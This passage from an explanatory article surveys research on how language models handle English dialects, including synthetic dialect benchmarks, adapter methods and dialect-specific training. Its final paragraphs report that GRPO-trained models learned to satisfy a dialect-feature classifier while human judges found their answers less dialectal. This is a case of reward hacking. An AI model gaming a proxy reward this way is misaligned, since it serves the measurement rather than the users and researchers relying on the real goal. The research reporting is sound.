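But dialect probably doesn't account for most of those 22 points. When GPT-4 had to guess freely, removing the dialect from the Indian conversations raised its score by only 0.2 points. The Indian conversations are also longer, averaging 57 words compared with 42 for the American ones, partly because the American players knew the target words better. Clues can also depend on local culture, as when one Indian player got a partner to say "Adele" by way of idli, a breakfast dish. Rewriting the dialect of a conversation doesn't add or remove clues like this.

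When GPT-4 could choose its answer from a list, its gap shrank to 6.3 points, and removing the dialect closed 4.6 of those points. The form of the English may therefore matter more when the answer is less obscure. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 160 Indian test conversations, of which 131 remained in the version without dialect, and GPT-4 sometimes summarized a conversation instead of rewriting it.

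A transformed copy keeps the content of the original text but can misrepresent the dialect, while real conversations show how people use the dialect but differ in content. A fair test needs speakers to express the same content in their own way, as ReDial's writers did, and to leave the instructions unchanged.

### Training on transformed text

Synthetic dialect is also training material. A team that finds its model weak in Indian English can run the training questions through Multi-VALUE and train on the result. Ziems and colleagues did this with RoBERTa:

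| Training text | SAE | Synthetic Indian | Gold Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| Synthetic Indian | 81.1 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Synthetic mixture of dialects | 80.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 |

Training on synthetic Indian English raised the score on synthetic questions by 4.2 points and the score on the corrected (gold) questions by 2.8, about two thirds as much. BERT's gains were almost identical, at 4.3 and 2.8. This is the best evidence that training on text generated by rules helps somewhat.

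Training on the mixture also lowered the SAE score by 1.2 points, while raising the score on gold Indian English by two. The gap between them shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9, but more than a third of that reduction came from the lower SAE score, so the change in the gap overstates the improvement in Indian English.

Keeping the SAE text in the training data seems to avoid most of the drop in scores. In VALUE, training RoBERTa on the original and AAE versions together changed its SAE scores on MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 and STS-B by at most 0.2 points and raised its gold scores on the same tasks by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

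### Learning a dialect or learning the rules

Multi-VALUE's cross-dialect results help to show how far RoBERTa learned the dialects and how far it learned the program's rules:

| Training text | Score on synthetic Indian | Score on synthetic Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Synthetic Appalachian | 79.0 | 71.2 |
| Synthetic urban AAE | 79.6 | 69.2 |
| Synthetic Indian | 80.3 | 67.2 |
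| Synthetic Singapore | 79.4 | 80.2 |

Training on Appalachian English improved results on Indian English by more than two thirds as much as training on Indian English did. RoBERTa is very unlikely to have learned how Indians write from Appalachian English. It may have learned features that both dialects share, or it may have become used to questions with words missing or out of place. The Singapore English results count against a general tolerance of odd grammar, because training on other dialects never helped much there, and training on Indian English made results worse. The model seems to have learned particular patterns that help wherever the same rules apply.

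Learning the patterns that the rules produce has some value, since speakers use many of them too. But closing the gap between scores on Standard American English (SAE) and on rule-written dialect text is evidence of understanding only if the model also improves on text that was not produced with the rules. A researcher without such text could train on some of the rules and test on the others. It would also help to confirm that the SAE score has not fallen.

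Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2024), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, ran something close to the first of these tests. They trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on word-game conversations and tested them on real Indian and Nigerian ones:

| Training conversations | Accuracy on real Indian | Accuracy on real Nigerian |
|---|---|---|
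| American | 30.3 | 36.1 |
| American, rewritten by rule | 27.2 | 33.5 |
| Real Indian or Nigerian | 27.2 | 31.3 |

Rewriting the American conversations made them slightly worse as training material. The real dialect conversations did no better, but there were only 31 Indian and 38 Nigerian ones, compared with 62 American ones. The test sets had fewer than 200 conversations, so a three-point difference is about five answers. Still, these results show no sign of the gain that text generated by rules produced on CoQA.

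Synthetic training looks better on a test of sensitivity. *DialectLLM* trained a model on dialogues a language model had written from eWAVE guidelines, then asked it to identify which of nine varieties each text came from in the International Corpus of English (ICE), a collection of real speech and writing. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 89.7% on Indian texts and from 27.3% to 55.3% on Nigerian ones. It fell slightly on Irish texts, from 31.2% to 29.2%, often because the model treated "wee" as Scottish, though both varieties use it. So the generated dialogues do match real usage in some way. But a model can also score higher on Indian texts by answering "Indian" more often, and the corpus's texts differ between countries in topic as well as language.

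### Adapters for dialects

Retraining a model for every combination of task and dialect is expensive. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the rest of the model stays fixed, and Held and colleagues designed TADA so that one adapter per dialect would work for every task. They took 1,000 SAE sentences, rewrote them with Multi-VALUE, and trained the adapter to give each rewritten sentence the same internal representation as its original. The main quantity it minimizes is

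L = ‖h(SAE sentence) − h(dialect sentence)‖

where h is the vector that the model uses to summarize a sentence. A second part of the training pushes the representations of individual words to look like SAE as well. At test time the dialect adapter sits in front of an ordinary adapter for the task, which then receives something close to the SAE it knows.

On versions of GLUE converted to dialect by rules, TADA raised RoBERTa's average score by 2.8 points for AAE, 3.9 for Singapore English, 0.4 for Nigerian English and 0.3 for Indian English. Most of the gains for AAE and Singapore English came from CoLA, the grammar task, where the AAE score rose from 14.1 to 29.5. Without CoLA, the average gains are about 0.8 points for AAE and 1.2 for Singapore English.

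On CoLA in particular, an adapter can recover the right labels without any understanding by learning to undo the rewriting rules, because the labels belong to the original SAE sentences. Held and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well TADA would work on natural dialect.

HyperLoRA, the method in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023), uses a second network to generate an adapter's weights from a dialect's list of eWAVE features, so a dialect can have an adapter without any training text of its own. Any gap in the eWAVE ratings would presumably carry over into the adapter.

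Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein paired real American conversations with Indian or Nigerian ones and trained an adapter to represent two conversations about the same word similarly. With these real pairs, the models got 35.7% of the Indian games and 41.9% of the Nigerian ones right. The figures were 32.8% and 37.1% with synthetic pairs, and 32.2% and 38.9% with no dialect adapter. Only 11 of the real Indian pairs had matching words, compared with 97 in the synthetic set. This suggests that a small amount of real dialect data may help more than a larger amount of synthetic data, though the test sets are too small to be sure.

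### What is hard to learn

The rules mostly change grammar, and grammar may be the easy part. In *We’re Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang changed Wikipedia sentences in nine artificial ways, trained BERT on different amounts of the changed text, and had it fill in a missing word. These are its percentages of correct tokens for four of the changes:

| Change | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
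|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings dropped ("boots" to "boot") | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Consonants exchanged ("boots" to "poodz") | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Words replaced by narrower ones ("boot" to "buskin") | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Words replaced by their opposites | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

On unchanged text, BERT scored 58.8 without extra training. It learned to handle dropped endings, the change most like a dialect rule, from a few hundred sentences. It needed a hundred times as much text to learn new words and meanings. Its performance on text with exchanged consonants improved at first and then levelled off, probably because of how the tokenizer splits unfamiliar spellings.

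These stress tests were each run only once, on an old model, and they include unrealistic spellings such as "poodz" for "boots". But they suggest that training on Multi-VALUE closes gaps so quickly because it teaches the kind of change that models learn fastest and leaves out vocabulary and spelling, which take longer to learn. A model that has caught up on the benchmark may therefore still have most of a dialect left to learn.

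### Training on real dialect

If synthetic text is poor training data, one alternative is to train on real text. In DiaLLM, Painter and colleagues continued the pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict raw text) of three open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties in ICE. They then trained the models to follow instructions.

They tested each stage on GLUE, on VALUE, and on BESSTIE, a set of reviews and comments that people wrote in British, Indian and Australian English. BESSTIE's two tasks are to judge sentiment and to detect sarcasm:

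| Model and stage | GLUE | VALUE | BESSTIE sentiment | BESSTIE sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.4 | 56.1 | 86.1 | 37.5 |
| after ICE | 59.1 | 50.3 | 89.9 | 42.8 |
| after instructions | 64.0 | 65.6 | 90.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 52.9 | 43.2 | 87.1 | 38.3 |
| after ICE | 46.6 | 38.8 | 87.3 | 34.9 |
| after instructions | 49.3 | 43.8 | 84.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 62.8 | 52.8 | 85.2 | 34.4 |
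| after ICE | 50.6 | 42.3 | 82.2 | 12.5 |
| after instructions | 50.8 | 43.7 | 82.5 | 25.8 |

Training on ICE, which contains real dialect text, made Qwen worse on VALUE, where the dialect text is generated by rules, but better on both tasks that use natural text. Someone who tested only on VALUE would have concluded that the training had failed.

The other two models don't show the same pattern. Llama's sentiment score barely changed and its sarcasm score fell, while Gemma got worse at everything. All three models' scores also fell more on GLUE than on VALUE, so the drop on VALUE looks like a loss of general ability at these tasks rather than of robustness to dialect.

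Qwen's split results may also reflect which dialects were in the training text, rather than whether the test text was natural or synthetic. The training text covers 18 varieties, including British, Indian and Australian English but not AAE, the dialect used in VALUE. Qwen's score might have fallen on a natural AAE test too.

Subtracting a model's VALUE score from its GLUE score does not give the dialect loss either. Painter and colleagues do not list the tasks behind the VALUE average, and the two averages seem to cover different ones. The original Qwen scored 12.3 points lower on VALUE than on GLUE, while RoBERTa lost only about one point in the original VALUE experiments. After instruction training, Qwen scored 1.6 points higher on VALUE than on GLUE, which would mean that it did better on AAE than on SAE if the tasks were the same. The original VALUE leaves out at least one GLUE task,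 MRPC, which could explain part of the mismatch.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

DiaLLM's main finding is that reading a dialect well and writing it are separate skills. Pretraining and instruction training largely determined the benchmark scores. Painter and colleagues added a final training stage that rewarded or favoured dialect in the models' own answers. This changed how the models wrote but usually had little effect on their scores.

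Before that stage, they had also trained versions of each model, each on answers that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in a single variety. For each variety, two annotators compared answers from the Llama version trained on that dialect with answers from one trained on standard English. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect version's answers more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English, where the two annotators hardly agreed.

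In the final stage, one method, GRPO, generated several answers to each prompt and rewarded the best. eWAVE features, identified by a classifier trained on Multi-VALUE's output, made up 80% of the reward, and keeping the meaning made up the rest. GRPO achieved the highest feature count in all three model families. But when people chose the most dialectal of three methods' answers, GRPO came last in every variety.

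A separate count made without that classifier found 0.87 dialect markers per 1,000 tokens in Qwen's GRPO answers, down from 2.34 before the final stage. Training had made Qwen very good at producing text that satisfied a detector of rule-written dialect, at the expense of dialect that other people or programs could recognize. For example, one Northern British answer included praise for advice that had helped with decisions that "align with me core values". The possessive "me" is genuine Northern British grammar, but the rest of the sentence reads like corporate English.
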